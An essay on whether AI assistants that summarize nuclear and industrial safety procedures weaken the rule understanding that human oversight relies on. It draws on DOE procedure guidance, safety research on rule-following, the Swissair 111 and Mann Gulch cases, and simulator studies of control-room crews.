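# Whether AI summaries of safety procedures weaken the rule understanding that human oversight relies on

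## Safety procedures, AI assistants and the question

A safety procedure is a written set of steps for a hazardous task, along with the conditions for using them. Nuclear plants, chemical works, airlines and hospitals all depend on safety procedures. Following the procedure is usually right, but sometimes the situation differs from the one its writer had in mind, and somebody on the spot has to decide whether the procedure still fits.

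Some companies now give their staff AI assistants, software built on language models that searches safety procedures, answers questions about them and summarizes them. A worker can therefore find out what a procedure requires without opening it. The worry is that people who read only summaries miss the rule understanding that others gain from working with the full text, meaning knowledge of what a rule is for, what it assumes and when it stops applying. If summaries erode this understanding, the people who supervise dangerous work may stop noticing when a rule does not apply, and noticing this is a large part of their job.

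### What a procedure contains

The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose sites include nuclear reactors and laboratories, issues guidance to the people who write procedures for them. Its *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (DOE, 1992) lists eleven elements that a procedure may have. Some are administrative, such as the table of contents and the revision number. Others help the user decide whether this is the right document. The coversheet names the equipment and the activity, so that a worker can check the procedure against the job. The introduction gives the purpose, scope and applicability, and the scope may list what the procedure does not cover. Three more elements come before the steps: precautions and limitations, which DOE reserves for hazards that affect the whole procedure or occur at several points in it; prerequisite actions, which the worker completes before starting; and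 acceptance criteria, which define the results that count as success.

A procedure's entry conditions are the stated circumstances for starting it. They matter most in a reactor control room, where the crew has to pick the right document while the plant is changing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, sorts operators' procedures partly by entry condition. General plant procedures cover planned work such as startup, shutdown and fuel handling. Off-normal procedures apply when an alarm or an operator's observation reveals a condition that could become an emergency if not corrected. Emergency operating procedures apply once plant readings have passed the limits of the reactor protection system.

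Conditions also appear among the steps. DOE's model document, a procedure for plug-welding vessels called reservoirs, has one subsection for reservoirs whose stems come out with pliers and another for reservoirs whose stems do not. If the pliers turn a stem but cannot pull it free, neither heading quite describes the case. To choose well, the welder or the supervisor they call needs some idea of why the writer separated the two cases. This is a small example of an applicability judgement, a decision about whether a rule or procedure fits the present situation.

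The written reason for a rule is called its basis, and workers will often not find it in the procedure. DOE has writers compile a technical basis (safety analyses, operating limits, lessons from past events), a management control basis (administrative requirements) and a design basis (design criteria, engineering standards, drawings). These go into a separate procedure history file. DOE gives five uses for this material, and answering workers who ask the reason for a rule is not among them: writing the procedure, simplifying its review, developing later revisions, resolving audit findings and analysing faults.

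The separation makes sense because users often work in difficult and stressful conditions and have to grasp instructions fast. DOE therefore tells writers to include only what relates directly to completing the task. For example, the model purpose statement for the welding procedure describes instructions for plug-welding and storing reservoirs but does not explain why they are plugged.

Procedure writers already leave most of the reasons for the rules out of the full text, and DOE lets them cut the detail further when the users are well qualified and the task is simple or frequent. This weakens the simplest version of the worry, that a summary hides explanations the full text provides. However, people who read the whole document still see the conditions (scope, limitations, prerequisites and branches), even if they aren't looking for them. A narrower worry therefore remains, that people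 who get short answers may miss conditions they did not know to ask about, and may lose practice in working out the reasons behind them.

People in different roles rely on different parts of a procedure. A worker carries out the steps, often with the pages at hand. A supervisor or planner decides which procedures a job needs and is responsible for the result. A control-room crew works through a procedure together and has to notice when it no longer covers the state of the plant. DOE expects operating staff not just to follow procedures but to use them appropriately and understand their significance for safe operation. Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much more than compliance is needed, with some holding that safety comes from following procedures and others that it comes from skill in applying them.

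### What AI assistants do with the documents

The US nuclear industry is a useful case because it relies heavily on paperwork and has adopted AI assistants quickly. In August 2026 the startup Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to the whole US reactor fleet. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company developed it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for plant operators; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. The release followed a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

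NIVA launched with two tools. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using NRC regulatory guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, and users can then ask questions about the results. It searches IRIS, an industry database of plant events, and documents from NEI, INPO and EPRI, according to EPRI's Robert Austin in his slides for an NRC symposium, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026).

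By that description, NIVA does not search an individual plant's operating procedures. This is slightly unclear because *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026), another set of EPRI slides, lists "procedures" among the Knowledge Assistant's offerings, and Axios mentions corrective procedures for equipment. Both seem to mean material that the industry shares. For a plant's own documents, Atomic Canyon sells a different product, Neutron, which World Nuclear News describes as connecting to a station's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

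Much of what NIVA searches is closely related to the reasons for the rules, such as the regulator's guides, research reports and accounts of what went wrong elsewhere. A supervisor who wonders why a limit exists may well find out sooner with NIVA. Neutron is the product whose summaries workers could read instead of the procedure for the job.

Pacific Gas & Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced its installation of Neutron in November 2024. The plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and a vice president there estimated that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Trouble with a single valve once set off a six-month investigation that pulled people away from their normal work. Staff wanted to type "find valve X" and get its whole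 history. The company aimed to cut retrieval from hours to seconds, as Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reported. Diablo Canyon's managers also want to use the tool for developing procedures and for training, which would bear much more directly on what people understand.

Both products first search for relevant passages, then use a language model to write an answer from them. Atomic Canyon trained a family of search models, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages of NRC records. These models turn passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and pick out those that best match a question. Richard Klafter, the company's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge that his team built the search stage first because language models hallucinate when they receive the wrong content. Even when the search finds the right passages, the language model may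 still leave out important details when it shortens them.

The closest example is a smaller tool at another company, Southern Nuclear, which runs Plant Vogtle in Georgia. Its Safety Advisor Copilot gives quick access to safety procedures and to guidance from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. According to *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), work planners use it to get the right safety information into a work package, and technicians use it to look things up. The lead of the plant's employee-owned safety program built it. Burkett, a communications manager at the company, praises the tool but does not measure what its users know afterwards. The company counts more than 850 active users across all its Copilot tools, not just this one.

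The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI companies had that year offered their tools to nearly all 94 US reactors, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes the article at length, adds that Nuclearn, a rival of Atomic Canyon, claims more than 65 US partners, whose staff use its products to prepare regulatory filings and find out how someone solved a problem before.

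The Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations," according to IEEE Spectrum. People use them for planning, research and paperwork. If they affect a control-room crew's judgement today, they do so indirectly, through what engineers, supervisors and operators learn or fail to learn between events. The tools may move closer to operations. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a third NIVA tool, for troubleshooting, in late 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International expects it to suggest possible points of failure and take staff step by step through mechanical problems. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are also bringing AI into operator training, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026).

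### Two kinds of oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor a process or an AI system and have the knowledge and authority to question it and step in. A plant with an AI assistant needs people to oversee the hazardous process, checking whether the work is safe and whether the procedure fits it. It also needs people to check whether the assistant's answers match the documents and whether these are the right documents.

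So far the industry's visible effort has gone into checking answers. NIVA's answers carry citations that staff can follow to the source, Nuclear Engineering International reports. EPRI's own troubleshooting chatbot goes further by producing a table of evidence for and against, with the document and page number for each item, according to Czeszumska's slides. Austin labelled his screenshots of NIVA "unverified output". When Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory agreed in 2025 to build a set of tests for such tools, the industry still lacked standard ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Czeszumska gives an early figure for a separate EPRI tool on decommissioning, which answered 80% of test questions correctly or partially correctly. The other 20% of answers were wrong, and the figure doesn't separate partially correct answers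 from correct ones. For procedures, partially correct answers can be the worst kind, because correct steps look complete even when their limiting condition is missing.

Even when an assistant's answer is correct, someone still has to judge whether it applies to the case at hand. In the example of the welder with the stubborn stem, suppose an assistant gives the steps for stems that come out with pliers and cites the subsection. The supervisor opens the citation, finds that the answer matches and approves it, but nobody has asked whether this stem will come out with pliers. A supervisor who knows that the procedure has two branches, and why, will probably ask. The same knowledge helps with checking answers, since someone who remembers both branches will notice when an answer contains only one. More accurate assistants make checking answers easier but do little to help the supervisor judge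 which branch applies to the stem.

### The argument

An AI summary, in what follows, is any shorter text or direct answer that a language model produces from a longer document. The case against relying on such summaries runs like this:

1. Overseers must sometimes judge whether a rule fits the situation.
2. That judgement needs rule understanding, beyond knowing the steps.
3. People gain and keep this understanding partly by working with the full procedure.
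4. An AI summary removes some of the content or effort that this depends on, and nothing replaces it.

Conclusion: AI summaries weaken the understanding that human oversight relies on.

Each premise can fail on its own. Premise 1, which is about hazardous work, would fail if writers could foresee nearly every situation and alarms and entry conditions always led people to the right procedure. People would then rarely have to judge whether a procedure fits the situation, and losing that ability would do little harm. Premise 2 fails if people can judge fit just by comparing the entry conditions with the instrument readings. An accurate summary that kept those conditions would then work as well as the full text.

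Premise 3 looks the most open to challenge of the four, given how DOE has its procedures written. If the reasons for the rules sit in a history file that workers seldom open, understanding must come largely from training, experienced colleagues and the work itself, and reading the full procedure may add little. But the conditions do appear in the full text, and a worker who reads the same limitation on every job has repeated chances to wonder why it is there. Settling this requires evidence about how people use procedures.

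Premise 4 claims that something is lost and that nothing makes up for it. The industry expects the opposite. Frank Sturniolo, a senior vice president at Constellation, told World Nuclear News that he hopes the tools will "support knowledge transfer", a pressing need in an industry with an ageing and shrinking workforce. The builder of Southern Nuclear's assistant describes it as having an expert's knowledge by your side on any job. The disagreement is partly about whether the assistant's knowledge can replace the worker's own. It might for a planner at a desk who has time to ask another question, but it is much less likely to help someone who does not realise there is a question to ask.

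The words "partly" and "some" make premises 3 and 4 easier to defend, but they also leave the size of the harm open. "Weaken" implies a comparison, so the answer also depends on what the assistants replace. Diablo Canyon's 15,000 hours were spent looking for documents. If staff now find the right page in seconds and then read it, they spend less time searching and may understand more than before. If they read only the assistant's answer, they save the same time but no longer read the procedure itself.

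## Following a rule and understanding a rule

Whether workers lose anything by reading an AI's answer instead of the procedure depends on how much they need to know beyond the steps. Safety researchers disagree about this. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Sidney Dekker (2003) described the two sides as models that guide organisations, usually implicitly, and listed four claims for each.

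| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best thought-out, and so the safest, way to do a job | A resource for action, which cannot specify every circumstance it applies to |
| What applying it takes | Mostly simple if-then matching: if this situation, then this checklist | Often skilled thinking, because a procedure cannot dictate its own application |
| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People judging well when to adapt a procedure, when not to, and how |
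| What organisations should do | Teach people the procedures and make sure they follow them | Find out why practice departs from procedure, and build people's skill at adapting |

### The evidence for each model

Supporters of Model 1 can cite a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' departures from basic procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that researchers who start from crashes are bound to find departures, because flights that end safely may contain about as many. To show that departures cause accidents, someone would have to count them on ordinary flights too. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the two disasters that Dekker uses against Model 1.

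Dekker uses the checklist that airline crews run before landing to argue that applying a procedure takes more than simple matching of rules to situations. Most of the items are mechanical (landing gear down, flaps out), and a computer could work through them on fixed logic. But when he wrote, no airliner had a fully automated version, because approaches differ in timing and workload and pilots have to decide when each item should happen.

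Dekker also doubts that procedures are enough for safe work, or always necessary. Workers in a labour dispute can stop the job from getting done just by following every rule. Crews on naval aircraft carriers kept a remarkable safety record while fitting new and heavier aircraft into their routine with very little written down. The crews worked out their rules in practice, so the example is evidence against relying on documents more than against relying on rules.

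The models differ most over what to do after an accident. After US fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, a headquarters in Europe sent out new rules in documents several inches thick. Dekker thinks this common reaction seldom works. He thinks organisations should study the gap between procedure and practice and train people to judge when to adapt. As an example, he cites "controlled shedding", in which an airline teaches its pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many. He admits that a general way to teach adaptation remains elusive.

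Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found much the same split. *The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, summarizes the strengths and weaknesses the review identified. Model 1 makes the rules and the penalties for breaking them clear to everyone. It suits novices and "golden rules", meaning checklists that help people work fast and prohibitions that nobody may break because the consequences are so extreme. But it handles anomalies badly, and it can lead to a culture of blame and leave workers with little power. Model 2 handles messy reality better and treats workers as experts, but auditors find it hard to check what the rules are, novices have little to go on, and managers may neglect to maintain the rules.

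Hale and Borys do not choose between them. Their framework for managing rules centres on monitoring and changing the rules. The people who follow a rule help to write it, then keep it up to date through regular, explicit discussion with their immediate supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts. Practical guidance from the same project breaks good rule management into nine steps, according to Personnel Today. Hale and Borys offered the framework for testing in the field, not as a proven method. It also requires a lot of supervisors. If a technician says that a limit makes no sense for a particular pump, the supervisor needs some idea of what the limit protects for the discussion to be useful.

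Hartley and colleagues looked for the two models in healthcare, construction and logistics, with 30 interviews or focus groups in each industry and 25 days of observation in each organisation. Managers in controlled environments tended to favour top-down rules, while expert workers in changing environments had more freedom to develop their own practices. Most workers mixed the two. Delivery drivers, for example, combined formal training in lifting with what they had learned from colleagues, and asked for help with a heavy load if a colleague was nearby and free. The researchers found that adapting a rule did not necessarily make work less safe. They give no counts, so it is hard to tell how often the workers judged well.

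### What understanding a rule involves

Even a firm believer in Model 1 has to decide whether a procedure applies to the situation at hand. For example, a simplified rule for storage tanks forbids entry until the oxygen meter reads at least 19.5%, because people pass out in air with too little oxygen. But the rule also keeps out a rescuer who carries clean air and has no need to wait. And it permits entry to a tank with plenty of oxygen and a little hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within minutes at a concentration of 0.1%, which hardly changes the oxygen reading.

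The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why rules fit their purposes imperfectly. People who make rules base them on features that usually go with their purpose. For example, a restaurant owner who wants diners to eat in peace might ban dogs, but the ban keeps out quiet dogs and still allows noisy people. Schauer calls such a rule over-inclusive, because it covers cases its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive, because it misses cases its purpose requires it to cover.

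People can often tell from a rule's wording whether it covers a case, but not whether applying it there serves its purpose. A "no dogs" rule, for instance, covers even a quiet dog. Good writers add exceptions and further conditions, and real tank-entry procedures call for tests for toxic and flammable gas as well as oxygen. But each addition is another rule with the same weakness. An exception for anyone wearing breathing apparatus would also cover someone whose cylinder is nearly empty.

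Rule understanding therefore includes several abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others. For the tank they would be:

- reciting the steps: read the meter, and go in if it shows 19.5% or more;
- giving the reason: people collapse in air with too little oxygen;
- stating the limits: the meter detects only oxygen, and only in the spot where someone holds it;
- recognizing a case outside the limits: noticing that the sludge in this tank may give off gas when boots disturb it, although nobody has mentioned gas.

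Simply complying with a rule requires knowing only its steps. A trainer, a procedure or an AI summary can also supply the rule's reason and limits, because people can write both down. But the worker has to recognize a case outside those limits at the tank, usually without a prompt. Knowing the limits helps, but a worker could list them correctly in a written test and still walk past the sludge. Testing readers only on what a text contained will therefore miss the ability that overseers need most.

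This bears on premise 2 of the argument. Comparing the entry conditions with the instrument readings is enough if the writer listed every condition that matters and the instruments measure them. For many procedures this may be true nearly all the time. Overseers need to understand the rule in the remaining cases, and how much that matters depends on how common and serious those cases are.

### The double bind

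Dekker is most concerned about people who face a surprise while following a procedure. If they keep to the procedure despite signs that it does not fit, they may cause harm, and others will blame them for rigidity. If they depart from it without knowing enough, they may cause harm, and others will blame them for the violation. He calls this a double bind. When managers respond by demanding more compliance, people want more evidence before they adapt, and an emergency may not leave time to collect it.

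Dekker's example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998, killing all 229 people on board. Drawing on a newspaper account, he uses the two pilots to illustrate the two models. The co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, delayed the decision about fuel and insisted on covering the checklists for smoke and fire.

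The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* describes a contrasting case. The pilots noticed an odd smell at 01:10:38 UTC. They saw a little smoke, which disappeared and then came back, and concluded that it came from the air conditioning. At 01:14:15 they asked to divert, naming Boston, and about a minute later accepted the controller's offer of Halifax, which was much closer. They began a fast but non-emergency descent, then turned away from the airport to dump fuel. One of them mentioned the air-conditioning smoke checklist at 01:22:33.

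At 01:23:45, thirteen minutes after the smell, the captain switched off power to the cabin, the first item on the checklist for smoke of unknown origin. The autopilot disconnected 24 seconds later, and other systems soon began to fail. The recorders show no earlier checklist action, so if the captain was following procedures by rote, he began very late. However, the first item on the air-conditioning checklist would have left no trace on the flight data recorder.

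An earlier descent would not have saved the aircraft. During the investigation, *SWISSAIR* (Koring, 2000), a Globe and Mail report, described simulations in which the pilots might have reached Halifax if they had grasped the danger and begun an emergency descent at once. The Board later calculated that, even with a perfect descent from 01:14:18 and everything working, the aircraft could have landed at 01:27 at the earliest. Systems were failing by 01:24, and by 01:25:41 the fire was coming into the cockpit through the ceiling. The slats, wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly, stopped working within the last five minutes. The fire may also have disabled the automatic brakes, and in that condition the aircraft could not have stopped on the runway. The Board concluded that, from the first smell onwards, the crew did not have enough time to land safely. Dekker's article was already in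 press when the Board published these findings in March 2003.

The crash is therefore not evidence that the people aboard would have lived if the crew had adapted the procedure instead of following it. It does show that understanding a rule requires knowing its assumptions as well as its steps and the reasons for them. The captain was an instructor who taught the smoke checklist in the simulator, and he made students explain the steps and consequences of using its main switch before they touched it. He certainly knew the steps and the reasons. But the checklists assumed that pilots can tell air-conditioning smoke from electrical smoke by sight and smell, and that isolating the source deals with the danger. Hardly anyone in the industry questioned these assumptions.

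The Transportation Safety Board of Canada judged that human senses cannot make the distinction reliably. It found that pilots typically did not know about the flammable insulation above the ceiling, and that in simulator exercises the smoke typically cleared once they took the right action. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin took 20 to 30 minutes and did not mention landing until the end. The checklist's writers needed to know when the rule stopped holding as much as the pilots did. The Board's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, a summary of the findings, lists modified checklists and new guidance for crews on smoke among the changes that followed.

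Dekker's case against following procedures also includes the Mann Gulch fire, which overran 16 firefighters in Montana in August 1949 and killed 13 of them. He says that the men who died were the ones who obeyed their organisation's rule to carry their tools everywhere, citing *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993). But according to *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993), a fire scientist's reconstruction of the last 20 minutes, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, ordered the crew to drop their heavy tools when the fire was 75 to 100 yards behind them. Rothermel also cites the official report, which places all the tools within a 100-foot circle. Weick himself, in the text that the US Forest Service reprinted, describes the paralysis that can follow a command to drop tools. The blog post *hang on to your tools* (2009) accuses Weick of an imaginative reading of his only source, Norman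 Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. This criticism does not affect the point about the tools, for which Rothermel relies on the official report.

The order the crew refused came about two minutes later. Dodge realised that they could not outrun the fire, so he lit the grass in front of him to burn off a patch where the main fire would have no fuel. He pleaded with the men to get into the burned patch. One reportedly answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" Nobody stayed with him. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived. Two others, who thought he meant his fire as a screen, climbed beside it to a gap in the rocks above and also survived. Rothermel attributes the refusal to the crew not understanding why Dodge was burning the grass. According to a paper on the US Forest Service website, Dodge gave his orders without stating his reasons, and he knew only three of the crew.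 Rothermel estimates that the men paused for 15 seconds at most, so Dodge had hardly any time to explain.

Mann Gulch is therefore poor evidence that obeying orders is dangerous, because the men who ran might well have lived if they had obeyed. It is much better evidence for the value of knowing the reason for an instruction, especially an unfamiliar one that seems senseless without an explanation.

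### A worked illustration

Dekker writes that pressure to comply gives people a more conservative "response criterion". The term comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. We can use the theory to express the double bind in numbers, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a person boils down every sign that the rule does not fit into one number, x. When the rule fits, x still varies from case to case, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the rule does not fit, x has the same spread but a mean of d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A larger d′ means that the person is better at telling the two situations apart. The person adapts whenever x is above a threshold, c. With Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the chances of the two errors are:

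- adapting when the rule fits: 1 − Φ(c)
- failing to adapt when the rule does not fit: Φ(c − d′)

| | d′ | c | Wrong adaptations | Failures to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| More pressure to comply | 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Less understanding | 1 | 1 | 16% | 50% |

Pressure to comply shifts the decision threshold (c), which reduces one error and increases the other. Understanding raises sensitivity (d′), so both errors can fall. If reading only summaries did weaken understanding, it would lower d′, and no amount of encouragement to "speak up" or "stick to the procedure" would make up for that.

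Both understanding and the available evidence affect d′. The Swissair pilots had no smoke detector above the ceiling, and the smoke that reached them was faint and intermittent. Better knowledge of the checklist's assumptions might have made them more suspicious, but a detector there would probably have raised d′ far more.

The illustration also overstates the benefits of adaptation, because in it every departure from an unsuitable rule succeeds. People can correctly see that a rule does not fit and then do something worse than following it. Dekker's warning about adaptations that fail applies here too.

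The percentages don't account for how rarely a good rule fails to fit a case. Suppose the rule fits 990 of 1,000 cases. The table shows how many errors each way of deciding would produce across all 1,000.

| Way of deciding | Wrong adaptations | Failures to adapt | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| d′ = 2, c = 1 | 157 | 2 | 159 |
| d′ = 2, c = 2 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| d′ = 2, c = 3.3 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
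| d′ = 4, c = 3.15 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

A person who judges each case with sensitivity d′ = 2 and threshold c = 1 makes about 16 times as many errors as one who always complies with the rule. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(99)/d′, where 99 is the ratio of cases that fit the rule to cases that don't. For d′ = 2 this is 3.3, and a person using it makes only slightly fewer errors than one who always complies. For d′ = 1 the best threshold is 5.1, which is so high that the person would almost never adapt.

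The result can reverse if the person's judgement is much better, as in the last row, or if failing to adapt does much more harm than adapting unnecessarily. If it does 100 times the harm, always complying causes 1,000 units of harm, while the person with d′ = 2 and c = 1 causes about 316. Nuclear plants and airliners probably have some procedures where always complying does less harm and others where using judgement does, so no single policy on compliance can suit them all.

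### When to follow the rule anyway

Schauer defends rules on similar grounds. A rule-maker accepts some bad results in unusual cases to prevent the larger number of mistakes people would make if each decided alone. This argument is strongest for novices, whose d′ is low and who will often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. But Dekker argues that pressure to comply makes it harder for people to develop judgement, which today's novices will need when they become supervisors.

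Time pressure is another reason to follow the rule, because the procedure's writer had time to think and the person in the emergency does not. This reasoning assumes that the person has the right procedure, and simulator studies of control-room crews have tested that assumption.

People working together also need to predict each other. Rothermel compares Mann Gulch with the 1985 Butte Fire in Idaho, where flames trapped 73 firefighters. They moved into clearings that crews had already prepared, each larger than a football field, and lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours. They were badly frightened, but they followed orders and nobody tried to run. Five needed hospital treatment and none died. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have been killed without the clearings and shelters. These firefighters also had survival training, which the men at Mann Gulch lacked, so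 obedience and preparation both helped. Rothermel cautions that they belonged to a large organisation that had been fighting the fire for some time, whereas Dodge's crew was making a first attack.

Some prohibitions should hold even for experts. Where one wrong exception could kill many people, justifying an exception takes such strong evidence that weighing each case is pointless. An absolute rule also protects people from their own reasoning, because workers who judge the evidence while they are behind schedule and want to get home have a motive to decide that today's case is special.

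*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's view that rules in organisations make clear how much risk is acceptable and act as a barrier against the pressure to do more and riskier work. It also reports a 2018 focus-group study by Weber and colleagues in which workers could point to a broken rule as grounds for halting a job, whether their own or a colleague's. A junior technician may find it easier to tell a manager that a job breaks a rule than that it feels wrong, and citing the rule does not require winning an argument about the reason for it.

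Havinga and colleagues' own observations were less encouraging. One of them spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, but they saw this as finding the best way to finish the job rather than as a safety decision. Procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom made them stop. If a crew could not comply with a procedure on a particular job, the next crew would probably have the same trouble, so stopping seemed to achieve nothing. The observations come from one company, whose crews could easily pass on a job, which a control-room crew cannot do. For a worker who does want to stop a job, the exact words of the rule are more useful than a paraphrase, and an assistant that finds them in seconds, with the page number, could make stopping easier.

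## How crews judge whether a procedure fits an emergency

The argument's first two premises are that overseers must sometimes judge whether a rule fits the situation, and that this judgement takes more than knowing the steps. Nuclear control rooms are a hard test of both, because the industry designed its emergency procedures to make such judgement unnecessary. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it introduced symptom-based procedures, which crews can follow without working out what has broken. The crew compares readings such as pressure, water level and radiation with the values in each step, and the results determine the next step or procedure until the plant is safe.

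The Westinghouse Owners Group maintains these procedures for most of the world's pressurized water reactors. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, quotes the group's description of an operator who "responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant". If crews anywhere can follow procedures without judging whether they apply, these crews should be able to. They also have long training and work from the full text, so any trouble they have cannot come from reading summaries.

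### Four simulated emergencies

The most detailed evidence comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the NRC. Two utilities ran specially designed emergencies on their training simulators, at one plant each, during crews' regular retraining. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part. Some were shift crews, and others were made up of administrative staff who kept up their operating licences. Most crews had four or five members and faced two emergencies, producing 38 cases for analysis.

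The researchers filmed the crews, transcribed their talk about the faults, and excluded actions that a crew took because the current step required them. They treated the remaining actions, such as checking a gauge that no step mentioned or getting out the plant's drawings, as evidence of the crew's own reasoning. This method misses anything that a crew noticed but never said aloud.

Both types of emergency involve the water that carries heat away from the reactor core. In the first, this water leaked at high pressure through two valves into a low-pressure system that runs outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The early signs wrongly suggested an ordinary leak inside the containment, because the low-pressure system's relief valve empties into a tank there, and the tank burst and set off radiation alarms. In the second type, the steam generators lost their supply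 of feedwater, so the reactor lost its normal way of getting rid of heat. While dealing with this, the crew had to open a relief valve and close it again, but the valve kept leaking even though its indicator showed it as closed.

| Emergency | Plant | Crews analysed | What the procedures left to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into the low-pressure system | 1 | 11 | Finding and stopping the leak, with no detailed guidance |
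| Leak into the low-pressure system | 2 | 9 | Seeing that a procedure for such leaks applied, although the steps did not lead to it |
| Loss of feedwater, never restored | 1 | 8 | Deciding whether to start a safety system by hand |
| Loss of feedwater, later restored | 2 | 10 | Deciding which steps no longer suited the plant |

### Finding a procedure that the steps did not lead to

Plant 2 had a procedure for this kind of leak. Crews could reach it from a step where they checked for radiation in the auxiliary building, next to the containment. The researchers timed the leak so that the radiation would appear only after the crews had passed this step. One of the nine crews found radiation at that step. Six reached the step too early, and two never reached it because they had already moved to another procedure. The rules for using the procedures gave them no reason to go back and check again.

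Most crews still worked out the problem. Five realised early that this was no ordinary leak because the reactor was losing water fast but the containment showed too few signs of it. The other four noticed signs that did not fit an ordinary leak, such as the burst tank. All nine suspected the two valves that were in fact leaking and asked staff outside the control room to restore power to them so that the crew could check that they were closed. Three crews used the leak procedure as guidance although its entry condition had not been met. Seven of the nine shut off the affected part of the low-pressure system, five on their own assessment and two because the leak procedure called for it.

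They had more trouble with a second break, in a heat exchanger, which let water leak into another cooling system. By the end, five crews had named the right component, one of them only after the instructor told them.

At plant 1 the crews did reach a relevant step, but it only required them to try to identify and isolate the leak. Eight of the 11 crews found a single explanation for all the symptoms. Two believed they had two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong in the low-pressure system. Three crews replaced an unlikely first explanation with a better one, and each time the better idea came from a different person.

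Ten of these 11 crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak, although no step in their procedure called for it. Six closed it straight away. Three of the four that held back said they did so because they had no written guidance. Before closing the valve, some crews considered whether this could cause harm, and reasoned that the pumps on that line were already off or that they could reopen the valve. Crews were careful about such departures. The supervisor who read out the steps usually asked the others for their opinion and sought approval from the senior person in the room.

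A crew that correctly judges that a procedure does not fit must still choose what to do instead. One crew at plant 2 got caught in a loop between two procedures. One had them stop most of the pumps because pressure was rising. With the pumps off, pressure fell, so they had to return to the previous procedure and restart them, and pressure rose again. Their technical adviser saw that "we're never going to get there this way" and suggested leaving the pumps off, so that the next check would come out differently and let them move on to the procedure for cooling the plant. The crew agreed. An expert on the procedures later told the researchers that it would have been better to restart the pumps as written and then ignore the exit that had led back into the loop. Both solutions depended on knowing why that exit was there.

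### Deciding whether a step applies

The step that best illustrates premise 2 told crews to check whether the pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing" and, if not, to return to the beginning of the procedure. The step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, which loses pressure. But pressure also falls when a crew deliberately cools the plant, as these crews were doing. In the two leak scenarios, 12 crews reached the step with pressure falling, and nine treated it as stable and continued. One senior supervisor reasoned, "It's pretty much controlled, so it's stable."

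Those nine crews were right, though comparing the gauge with the procedure's wording alone would have led to the wrong answer. It is less clear how much understanding they needed. Their training and the background documents, which contain the basis for the procedures, already covered falling pressure during cooling, so they were partly applying a second written rule about how to read the first. They still had to decide whether cooling explained the whole fall or something had broken as well. One crew reviewed the cold water it was pumping in and how fast it was feeding the generators, and agreed that these accounted for what they saw.

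In the last, more demanding scenario, crews restored the feedwater by an unusual route and then had to resume their earlier procedure, which assumed the usual arrangement. One step required them to close the valves the feedwater was now flowing through. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem and warned in their 1983 users' guide that "some judgment is required by the operator" at such points. This strongly supports premise 1, because the writers aimed to leave as little to judgement as possible. All eight crews that reached the step skipped it. One supervisor said, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again".

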